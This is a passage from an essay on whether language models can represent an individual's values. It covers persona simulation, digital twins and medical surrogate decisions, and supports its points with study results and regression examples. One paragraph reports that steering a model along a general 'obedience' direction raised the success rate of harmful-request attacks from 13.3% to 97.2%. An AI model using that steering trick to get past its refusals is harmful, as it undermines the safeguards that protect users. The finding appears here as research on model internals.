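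Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details made almost no difference to the predictions. This is little evidence about moral profiles, since the experiments included tasks such as deciding whether a string of letters is an English word. Binz and colleagues also tested a model that developers had fine-tuned on human behaviour, and it predicted people better than the original model did, even on new tasks. The effect of post-training therefore depends on what the model is trained to do. An assistant trained to give good answers may lose some of its ability to predict the answers other people would give.

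### Choosing what to ask

An extrapolation involves several steps, even if a chatbot runs them together in one reply. The model may choose questions to ask Ana, and it has to summarise what it knows of her, fill in missing background, choose which arguments to imagine her hearing, and give a verdict. A weak pull toward the default at each step can add up to a strong one. If five steps each kept 80% of Ana's distance from the default, only 33% would remain, and an answer of 20 based on her record would become 53.6.

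The model's defaults can affect which questions it asks. A standard method picks the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. For a yes-or-no question that Ana will answer clearly, the expected gain is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where p is the probability of a "yes". If the model thinks there is an even chance that Ana regards promises to the dead as fully binding, the expected gain from asking her is 1 bit. If it puts the chance at 5%, the gain is only 0.29 bits, and a question about whether she prefers local charities may look more useful. A prior that is too narrow can therefore lead the model to skip the question that would have corrected it.

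Ana's earlier answers may help less than they should. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that a model's beliefs often contradict the earlier questions and answers even when the prompt includes them, so the model could choose its next question on a false basis. The wording of a question can also distort her record. "How would you balance the dead man's wishes against the children's lives?" presupposes that Ana would balance them, and if she answers out of politeness, her record will contain a compromise that she never proposed.

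### Summarising the person

A long record usually has to be condensed into a short description, for example when a chatbot keeps notes between conversations. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had language models summarise 154 interviews in which Americans described the main chapters of their lives. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". Another man had done well at school before family troubles and addiction, but a summary left out the early success and said his whole life had revolved around addiction.

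Summaries that describe people more kindly can leave out just as much. One woman recalled feeling so overwhelmed while training for her first job that she didn't take it. A summary written by a person includes this, but one by a small Llama model omits it, describes her as excelling at work, and lists themes such as gratitude, resilience and personal growth. A summary of Ana in this style might call her a compassionate nurse with a deep faith. That would be true, but it would leave out the letter she delivered by hand, and nothing in the summary would lead a later step that used only the summary to treat her promises as special.

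Public consultations offer a rough parallel. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented people who believed they held a minority view less well than it represented everyone else. One person's unusual commitment differs from a minority opinion in a crowd, but both are easy to leave out of a short summary.

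Models also have trouble finding the relevant part of a record. In *CUPID* (2025), they had to infer what a user would want from earlier conversations, and none reached 60% on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken preferences. Some inferred what common sense would suggest for the request, and others made up preferences without clear evidence. Giving them only the conversations from the same context raised scores by about 20 to 30 points, so they could use much of the evidence they had appeared to ignore once someone had found it for them.

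### Inventing missing background

Ana's profile doesn't include her upbringing or her views on foreign aid. If the model writes her a fuller biography to make the simulation more lifelike, it has to make these up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as a model writes more of a person's profile. They started with profiles based only on census data, such as age, sex, race and state. A model then added measurable details such as income and occupation, then subjective ones such as political affiliation and leisure interests. In the last version, it wrote a free-form description of each person.

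Li and colleagues generated about a million of these personas with six open models and asked models to answer as each persona would. In simulations of American presidential elections, the census profiles came closest to the real results. The simulated voters shifted left as the amount of model-written content grew, until every state voted Democratic in one simulation of the 2024 election. Personas written by one model produced similar distortions when another model answered for them, so the bias can come from the biography itself.

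On other topics, as the personas became more elaborate, they more often preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper ordinary one, a liberal arts degree to a scientific or technical one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the results show a drift but can't establish that it is an error. The persona descriptions may partly explain the drift, because they became more positive as they grew longer, with many words like "love", "proud" and "community" and hardly any mention of hardship. Yi-34B, a Chinese chat model, leaned to the right instead, so the direction of the drift depends on the model.

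Invented details can also come from a group stereotype. *The Personality Trap* (2026) asked models to write personas with extreme personality scores. When the researchers maximised psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made many more of the personas LGBTQ+. For Ana, a model would be more likely to invent unquestioning obedience to her church, which would be a stereotype, or a moment at a deathbed when she learned that the living come first, which would be closer to the model's own default.

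The damage is worse if the model then treats a detail it invented as evidence. With a prior of 70 and t = 25, the estimate for Ana was 33.2. If the model invents a memory that points to 70 and gives it as much weight as her real record, the estimate rises to 48.8, although there is no new information about her. A model could avoid this by marking the details it invented and giving them no weight, but then there would be little reason to invent them.

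### Choosing the arguments

The model also determines which considerations Ana encounters while she reflects. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that people and models cite when judging everyday conflicts. The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and had a model rewrite the posts so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise them. Each dilemma came with many human verdicts and the reasons for them. The researchers collected the same number of verdicts and reasons from language models, then sorted all the reasons into 60 values.

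Nine of the ten most common values were the same for the models and the people. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while the people's top ten made up only 35.2%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. A duty to the dead would probably fall outside the top ten, among the values that made up 64.8% of the people's mentions and 18.4% of the models'.

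Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the human reasons came from many people and each set of model reasons came from one system. A single commenter might rely on fewer values than the models did. The result still matters because an extrapolator has to stand in for many different people. If it draws on the same few values each time, Ana and Ben will both hear a good deal about autonomy and well-being.

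Simulated people can also be easier to persuade than real ones. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had 2,788 Americans discuss controversial topics in groups of four and recorded each person's private opinion before and after. They then built a simulated twin of each participant from the person's demographic details, initial opinion and stated reasons, and had the twins discuss the same topics. The twins' opinions converged much more strongly than the real participants' did. Fine-tuning on human conversations reduced this excess convergence, but the twins still didn't change their minds quite as people do.

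This is worrying for anyone simulating Ana's reflection as a debate, because the same model would probably write her opponent's arguments, her replies and the point where she gives way. Real people sometimes hear a good argument, fail to answer it and keep their view, and they may be right to. If the imagined Ana always yields to the last good argument, the arguments the model produces will determine her final view.

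### Giving the verdict

The model's default can return in the conclusion even after a fair debate. Russo and colleagues compared the share of models' verdicts that found a behaviour acceptable with the share of people who did. The two shares were close on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the shares differed by about 34 percentage points for the GPT models, and even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. People are most likely to want an extrapolation for these divisive dilemmas, since they rarely need one for questions with a widely shared answer, such as whether Ana opposes stealing from patients.

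In *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) asked seven models to answer moral questionnaires as 200 randomly generated people. On average, about 60% of the answers to a question were the same. They called this inertia, but they had no human answers for comparison, and real people also agree on many such questions.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for an explanation. They compared values a model expresses unprompted with values a prompt tells it to hold, using answers to the same user questions with and without an instruction such as "You value Stimulation". For each condition, they took the model's internal activity during answers that expressed the value and subtracted its average activity during answers that didn't. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, and adding it during a new answer makes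 the model express the value more.

The directions for unprompted and prompted values partly overlapped. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the unprompted direction raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points, and adding the prompted one raised them by 2.21. When the researchers removed the overlap from each direction, the unprompted effect fell to 0.47 but the prompted effect fell only to 1.62. An instruction to hold a value therefore seems to add something beyond the value itself.

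Much of this addition was the same for all ten values tested, and it appears to be a general tendency to obey. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B while a prompt encouraged the model to answer harmful requests raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 13.3% to 97.2%. Prompting for a value also made answers less varied and more reliant on obvious words, such as "success" for achievement. This may explain why a reply about the will can be full of Ana's faith and still reach the usual compromise, since the model can obey an instruction to sound like her without giving her promise more weight. However, Han and colleagues tested single values named in the prompt, while Ana's record mostly shows her values through her actions.

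## What medical surrogates show about projecting one's own values

If a stroke left Ana unconscious and she had written no instructions, her doctors would probably ask a close relative, such as her sister, whether to keep her on a ventilator. Most American states tell this relative, called a surrogate, to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose, even if the surrogate would prefer something else. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) quotes a classic formulation, in which the surrogate asks what the patient would decide if they "miraculously were to awaken for a few moments".

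A surrogate's task is easier than extrapolation because Ana would wake up with the values she had last week, rather than those she might reach after years of further reflection. Researchers can also check surrogates' answers by asking people who are still well the same questions.

### How accurate surrogates are

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their systematic review of 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies described 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops. Patients said what they would want, and surrogates separately predicted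 their answers. Across 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

Hypothetical scenarios can only show whether a surrogate knows what someone says about an imagined illness, and people's preferences sometimes change once they are ill. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates are less than 68% accurate in real cases, when they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts.

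The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the patients agreed with one another. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007) covers 2,750 married couples, mostly in their sixties. One member of each couple predicted whether the other would want to stop life-prolonging treatment if dying in severe pain with a clear mind, or if dying with little pain but limited ability to speak, walk or recognise people. The predictions were right 74.1% of the time in the pain scenario and 87.0% in the other. But 79.9% and 92.5% of the spouses, respectively, wanted treatment stopped, so a stranger who always answered "stop" would have been right more often.

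### Predicting that others want what we want

Surrogates may do worse than this simple rule because they use themselves as a guide. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) studied 60 college students who predicted a parent's wishes, and 361 elderly outpatients whose chosen surrogates predicted theirs. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's. Most of their errors came from projection, or assuming that the other person shared their preferences. But surrogates were right more often when they projected than when they predicted a wish different from their own, since relatives often want the same thing.

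Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships about a burdensome treatment that would either restore health or leave the patient bedbound or unaware. They varied the chance of success from 90% down to 10% to find the point at which each participant would refuse. Participants chose for themselves, chose for their partner, and predicted their partner's own choice, in random order. On average, the cut-off they predicted for their partner was within 2 percentage points of their own, and the difference was not statistically significant.

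This is weaker evidence of projection than it looks, because Batteux and colleagues never asked the partners what they wanted. The partners may have wanted the same thing as the participants. Two averages can also match even if individual participants predicted that their partners would differ from them.

In the experiment, participants accepted treatment for their partners at a chance of success nearly 5 points lower than they thought their partners would accept. Their decisions were also related to their own preferences, even after the researchers accounted for what they predicted their partners would want. So a surrogate can form a view of what the patient wants and then decide differently, perhaps because they can't bear to lose the patient.

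### Measuring projection

To separate projection from real similarity, researchers can fit a regression across many pairs:

prediction = a + b × (patient's answer) + c × (surrogate's own answer) + error

The weight b measures how closely predictions follow the patient's answer when the surrogate's own answer is held fixed. The weight c measures how closely they follow the surrogate's own answer when the patient's is held fixed, so a positive c is evidence of projection.

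Surrogates' predictions can resemble their own answers even when they aren't projecting, so checking for a resemblance is not enough. In Moorman and colleagues' data, the preferences of husbands and wives had a correlation of 0.285. If a husband predicted his wife's preferences perfectly, his predictions would therefore correlate with his own preferences, even though his b would be 1 and his c would be 0. A husband who always gave his own answer would have a b of 0 and a c of 1, but he would still be right fairly often and might seem to know his wife's preferences.

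Moorman and colleagues estimated the standardised weights as 0.137 for the spouse's preference and 0.742 for the surrogate's own. These weights imply a correlation of about 0.35 between the surrogates' predictions and their spouses' real preferences. Of that, 0.21 comes from surrogates relying on their own preferences, which happened to resemble their spouses' (0.742 × 0.285, the correlation between the couples' preferences). The pattern was much the same for men and women, and for couples who had discussed the subject and couples who hadn't.

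Careless answers can distort these weights. If a wife's survey answer doesn't accurately reflect what she wants, her husband's answer may contain extra information about her real preference, which would make c positive even if he isn't projecting. Moorman and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating the preference behind each person's two answers instead of treating either answer as exact.

A surrogate with a positive c may still have reasoned well, because someone who knows little about another person can sensibly treat their own view as a clue to what that person wants, which is a form of shrinkage. But for many of these surrogates it was a poor clue. The published percentages imply that in the pain scenario, about 70% of the surrogates who would have continued treatment for themselves had a spouse who wanted to stop.

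### What happens when the patient left no instructions

Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, avoided the problem of similarity by using hypothetical patients. They asked 1,445 American adults what a surrogate should choose for a hospitalised 85-year-old, and what they would want for themselves. They randomly varied whether the patient had left written instructions. The table shows how many respondents chose life-extending treatment for a patient with dementia.

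| Patient's known wishes | Respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves | Respondents who wanted life-extending care even if they lost their independence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or unsure | 11% | 51% | 40 points |
| Comfort care | 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| Life-extending care | 66% | 84% | 18 points |

Respondents' own preferences mattered most when the patient's wishes were unknown, but they still mattered when the patient had given clear instructions. Some of this influence may reflect open disagreement with the patient, because respondents judged what the surrogate should choose, not what the patient would want. More than a quarter of respondents overruled patients with dementia who had asked for life-extending care.

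Interviews suggest how surrogates can project their own values without intending to overrule anyone. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020), 24 older people made decisions for their partners and then explained them. Nearly all said they meant to follow their partner's wishes, but when unsure of those wishes, some fell back on how they would decide for themselves. In the 2019 experiment, people who had discussed the subject with their partner felt they knew more about their partner's wishes, and those who felt they knew more were more confident. But discussion didn't bring their decisions any closer to their own predictions of what their partner would choose. A surrogate's sincerity and confidence are therefore poor evidence that a decision is the one the patient would make.

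### Putting the model default in the regression

Researchers can test a language model with the same method by using the model's default answer in place of the surrogate's own. They would get the default by giving the model an empty profile, then check whether its predictions for real people lean towards that default after accounting for what those people said. They would again need to control for similarity, here between the default and each person's own answer, because a model that ignored the profiles would still predict well for people who agree with the default.

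There is a complication that doesn't arise with married couples. Each surrogate has their own answer to a question, but a model has roughly the same default for everyone. With one model and one question, c can't be separated from the constant a. The test therefore needs many questions, or several models with different defaults. It should also include the human average, because the default will often resemble it:

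prediction = a + b × (person's answer) + c × (model default) + d × (human average) + error

A positive d may reflect sound shrinkage towards what people generally think. A positive c with the other terms held fixed suggests substitution, because the model's own view then affects its predictions in a way that neither the person's answer nor the human average explains. Swapping in another person's profile could test more directly whether the model responds to the person at all.

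Even this regression needs an answer the person actually gave. Ana can say what she thinks about the will today, but nobody can know what she would say after years of reflection. A low c on present-day questions would therefore be only indirect evidence that a model extrapolates her values fairly.

### Predicting preferences with an algorithm

A computer might predict patients' wishes as well as their surrogates do. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very crude version of this idea, a rule predicting that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the patient except the medical situation. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

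A generic answer can match the accuracy of people who have known the patient for decades. This was part of the case for a patient preference predictor, which would use a large survey about hypothetical treatments to predict a patient's choice from the answers of similar people. Critics object that it uses the wrong kind of evidence. Even if it correctly predicted that Ana would refuse a ventilator, it would be relying on, for example, what other Catholic women in their fifties want, and not on her reasons.

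In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) respond to this objection by proposing the P4, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers or choices in specially designed experiments. Their example is S, a 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor based on similar women might predict that she would want tube feeding stopped, while one trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it to continue.

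Some versions of the P4 could reintroduce projection. One would also train on relatives' answers about what the patient would want. Moorman and colleagues found that such answers depend mostly on the relatives' own preferences. Another version would start from a model trained on population surveys instead of a general-purpose one. Where the patient's own texts gave no guidance, its predictions would presumably be closer to the human average than to an assistant's default. This seems an improvement, although it would still fail patients with unusual wishes.

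*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the proposal against its critics. Several critics doubted that language models are accurate or consistent enough, and one noted that politeness or word choice in a prompt can change the output. Earp and colleagues accept that these problems are real but think they call for experiments. They point out that two of the sceptics have since helped build a similar prototype, using somewhat different methods, that was up to 70.6% accurate. That is about as accurate as human surrogates are typically estimated to be, but it doesn't show how much the prototype relied on anything specific to the patient, since a generic rule can do equally well on some sets of questions.

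Critics also objected that nobody can confirm a prediction about a patient who can no longer answer. Earp and colleagues agree, and add that even patients who recover may have been changed by their illness. They suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are about to lose that ability. This is a good reply for treatment choices, but it helps less with extrapolation, because the more reflective Ana is hypothetical and researchers can't interview her.

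Surrogates seem open to such tools. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else, and 21 supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy, though they generally thought surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they based decisions on the patient's best interests, so a better prediction of the patient's wishes wouldn't have helped them.

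### Who bears the errors

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which patients get the wrong answer. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) asks of AI surrogates, "Whose moral universe does the model inhabit?" Under a common standard of fairness, an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. But of two patients with the same diagnosis and prognosis, one may care most about personal independence and the other about religious duty. Ahmad calls treating them alike "moral erasure".

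Ahmad also argues that some errors about resuscitation are more serious than others. Relatives or doctors can review a decision to continue treatment, but wrongly withholding it may be irreversible. His paper has no data of its own, but in Moorman and colleagues' pain scenario, always answering "stop" would be right for about 80% of spouses, and every error would withdraw treatment from someone who wanted to live longer. Ahmad suggests penalising such errors more heavily when training a system. That would protect these patients but lead to more unwanted treatment for others, and it wouldn't help the system tell the two groups apart.

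### How far stated preferences move a model

In most of the surrogate studies, someone has to guess the patient's wishes. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested what happens when the patient states a preference. He gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 an oncology case and a cardiology case, each in 13 versions. One version said that the patient had stated no preferences, and the others each added a sentence such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." The models recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

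When the patient stated no preference, ratings averaged 3.5 for GPT-5.2, 3.0 for DeepSeek-R1, and 2.0 for Claude and Gemini. Adding a preference moved the ratings by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, or 13% to 27% of the full scale. The gap between the highest and lowest defaults was therefore larger than the average effect of a stated preference on any model. Eight of the preferences clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in the right direction for all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude's for six, and Gemini's for five.

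All four models marked the patient's values as acknowledged every time. This is to be expected because the instructions told them to take stated values into account and included a true-or-false field for whether they had. Still, the result shows that a model can acknowledge a preference without following it.

The small shifts are harder to interpret. A model that starts at 2.0 can become only one point more cautious, and sometimes the medical facts leave little room for preference. Nobody established how far each recommendation should have moved. The ratings also came from the models themselves, so one model's 2 may describe the same treatment as another's 3.

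Basu also varied the instructions to GPT-5.2 on the cardiology case. Telling it to list the patient's values and explain how each affected the decision reduced the average shift from 17% of the scale to 15%. Having it score each treatment option on several criteria, or report its default before answering, raised the shift to 23% and the number of correct directions from four to five out of eight. With a single case and one run per condition, none of these differences was statistically significant.

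## Whether simulated individuals answer like the person or like an average

Basu could not say how far a patient's stated preference should have moved the models, because he had no right answer to compare with. Researchers who simulate real people can compare a language model's answers with the person's own. They give the model a long profile of someone and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They often call such a simulation a digital twin.

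These studies test whether a model can predict what people think now, not what they would think after years of reflection, and a model could do one well and the other badly. But a model that can't distinguish Ana's present views from the average person's has little basis for predicting what she would think after reflection. The published results also look contradictory, because some simulations resemble the model's default more than the person they represent, while others resemble the person more.

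### What 500 answers add to an empty profile

Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, simulated 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each person's profile contained all of these answers, about 128,000 characters of text. The participants then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects including misinformation, privacy, hiring and taxes, and GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as if it were each participant. This gave 164 outcomes to compare, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article.

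For each outcome, accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the simulation's, divided by the range of the scale. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her simulation answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had simulations that gave higher answers.

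| What the answers were based on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty profile | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full profile raised accuracy by only 0.014 over an empty one, and it did not do significantly better than 14 facts such as age, religion and political party. It helped more with the correlation, although 0.197 is still low. (The correlation for the empty profile isn't zero because, as Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, an earlier version of the paper, explain, some participants saw different versions of a question.)

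A profile can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. If two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 for both is wrong by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also wrong by one point each time, but it ranks the two people correctly. On the actual question, the correlation was 0.105 with demographic facts and 0.555 with the full profile, while accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907.

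Peng and colleagues also measured how far the simulations had moved from the model's default. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-profile answers were on average 0.175 away from the empty-profile answers and 0.252 away from the participants' own. The profile changed the answers a good deal without bringing them much closer to the participants', much as GPT-5.4's answers changed when it was given a user's country. Some of the 0.175 is noise, because the researchers ran GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its answers vary a little at random.

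Substitution would produce this pattern, but so would reasonably pulling estimates toward a prior when there is little evidence about the person. The difference depends on whether the prior is centred on the human average. In these studies, the simulations' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from estimating the average by asking only ten people. The prior was therefore somewhat off-centre even for the group as a whole.

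### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. They had preregistered the studies and the correlation measure but not this analysis, so its results are best treated as hypotheses to test.

Peng and colleagues call the first distortion insufficient individuation. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the simulations' answers varied less than the participants'. They take this, along with the closeness to the empty profile, as evidence that the model shrinks people too strongly towards its default. They may be right, but a narrow spread is weaker evidence than it seems, as the arithmetic below shows.

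The simulations also relied on group stereotypes. Full-profile answers differed by only 0.132 from the answers the model gave when it had only demographic facts, though this may be partly because both sets came from the same model and share its errors. A study of attitudes to fees and surcharges gives a clearer example. Conservative participants supported price regulation less than liberal ones did, and the simulations exaggerated this gap by overstating liberals' support.

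The simulations were more accurate for some participants than for others, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. They tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The model would probably predict Ana, who is devout, less accurately.

Other errors had a consistent direction. Simulated participants were more likely than real ones to say that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less invasive of their privacy. Of the five distortions, these ideological biases are the closest to direct evidence of substitution, because a model that lacked information about individuals but represented the population accurately would not shift the average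 answer in one direction.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Simulations correctly answered questions about fees that participants got wrong, and they more often chose the option that is rational by textbook standards. The exceptions were famous experiments, where they tended to reproduce the published result. For example, people often stick with whichever option a form has already selected, as a classic study of organ donation showed. The simulations showed this effect strongly for organ donation, while the participants showed none. In a less familiar test about green energy, only the participants showed the effect.

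A model that knows too much to represent Ana's factual mistakes will have trouble telling which of her views depend on them, even though the extrapolation is meant to remove those mistakes. If she opposes overriding the will partly because she underestimates how many children the nets would save, correcting the number should shift her view, but it should not if she opposes it because of the promise.

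Part of the weak performance comes from the profiles. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program, XGBoost, to predict each outcome from the same profiles, using other participants' answers to the same question as examples. Even with 650 participants, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. Without any such examples, GPT-4.1 matched the correlation XGBoost reached with about 180 participants. So GPT-4.1 used a fair amount of the information in the profiles about how people differ, but more than 500 answers about personality and reasoning don't reveal much about whether someone will share an article.

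Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, DeepSeek or two versions of Gemini didn't improve the results either. The best result, an average correlation of 0.232, came from setting GPT-4.1's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in its answers. Replacing the full profile with a summary about a tenth as long made little difference.

### Separating the person from the average

As in the surrogate studies, a generic answer can score well on accuracy. Lee Cronbach pointed out this problem in 1955, when psychologists were testing how well people judge one another. He showed that a judge's overall score combines four components. Elevation is whether the judge's ratings are too high or too low overall. Differential elevation is knowing who tends to give high answers in general. Stereotype accuracy is knowing which questions most people agree with (the stereotype is of the typical person,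 not of a demographic group). Differential accuracy is knowing how a particular person differs from others on a particular question.

Ahn and colleagues, who draw on related work by Cronbach, apply a similar split to simulations:

answer = human average for the question + the person's general tendency + their question-specific deviation + noise

A person's general tendency is how far their answers lie above or below average across all questions. The rest of their difference from the average on each question consists of a question-specific deviation, which would recur if they answered again, and noise, which would not. Ana's belief that promises to the dead are fully binding would show up as a question-specific deviation, since she could hold it without agreeing more with statements in general.

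To find out how much a model knows beyond the human average, Ahn and colleagues subtract that average from both the person's answer and the prediction:

d = person's answer − human average for the question

d̂ = model's prediction − human average for the question

de-meaned R² = [correlation of d and d̂]²

They calculate the correlation between the predicted and real deviations across all pairs of a person and a question. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation, and 1 means there is a perfect one.

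| Statement (agreement from 0 to 100) | Human average | Ana's answer | Prediction for Ana | Ben's answer | Prediction for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to the dead is fully binding | 50 | 90 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Property rights outweigh most gains in welfare | 50 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Stealing from a patient is wrong | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Cruelty to patients is acceptable | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

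The predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with the answers, nearly all of it because the predictions reflect people's general condemnation of theft and cruelty. After we subtract the human average for each question, Ana's answers deviate by +40, −30, 0 and 0, while the model's predictions for her deviate by −5, −10, −5 and +5. Across both Ana and Ben, the correlation between these deviations is 0.15, and the de-meaned R² is only 0.02. The model's predictions are off by 18.75 points on average, slightly worse than the 17.5 points from predicting the human average for both people on every question.

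### How much of the person a model recovers

Real simulations did about as badly. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, de-meaned R² was 0.10% with an empty profile, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full profile, all at a temperature of zero. In the three other datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, it ranged from 1.83% to 10.77%. The predictions from the full profile were still better than chance. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned them to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never rose above 0.036%.

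In all four datasets, predicting the human average for everyone was more accurate than using the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a scale of 100. This comparison favours the average a little, because the average comes from other participants' answers, which the model usually hadn't seen. Still, it shows that a high accuracy figure can be misleading. One set of simulations reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers, while the human average reached 92.6%.

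Ahn and colleagues tested whether a low score could be explained by people's deviations from the average being mostly random. They used a survey that had asked 2,058 people the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They found that 61.2% of the variance in the deviations was stable, so no predictor could have achieved a de-meaned R² much above 61%. The simulations, which used GPT-4.1-mini in this test, achieved 5.28%.

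| Part of the deviation from the human average | Share of variance | Recovered from the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Question-specific deviation | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | None | None |

The model therefore did worst on the largest stable part, which is also where idiosyncratic commitments would appear. The earlier answers in the table are a demanding comparison, because they were answers to the same questions the model was tested on and the model was not given them. But they show that most of what the model missed was a lasting feature of the person.

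The model did much better on some questions than others. On ten questions about which policies participants supported, the question-specific part it recovered made up 13.4% of the variance in their deviations. On 29 unrelated questions it made up only 0.4%, although people's stable question-specific deviations were about as large there. Either the profiles contained little relevant information or the model failed to use it. A simple regression on the same records reached a de-meaned R² of 15.35%, which suggests that some of the signal was available. However, the regression was trained on other people's answers to each question, which the model lacked.

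The fine-tuning that widened the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions also reduced the question-specific deviations the model recovered, from 4.31% of the variance to 1.71%. In another fine-tuned model, they fell from 5.67% to 0.52%. The typical gap between GPT-4.1's average answer and the human average also grew with training, from 8.6 points to 20.3.

The way Peng and colleagues trained the model may explain some of this. Each training example presented a participant's questions with every answer hidden, and the model learned to fill them in. It could use the answers already filled in to predict later ones, but it started with no information about the person. This may have taught it to produce believable answers for an invented person more than to infer the views of someone described in a profile.

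### Simulations that came closer to the person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got much better results with a different kind of profile. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on current issues and following up on their replies. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American poll), a personality questionnaire, five economic games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. In the 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 answered on their behalf.

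The researchers compared several profiles on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, after removing 27 that overlapped with the interview. They always withheld the participant's answer to the question being tested.

| Source of the answer | Agreement with the participant |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
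| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview with 80% removed | 67.1% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Full interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on demographic facts barely improved on giving everyone the most common answer. Those based on interviews and surveys together improved on it by 13.5 percentage points, closing about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. Unlike the simulations in Ahn and colleagues' data, these did better than an answer that ignores the person.

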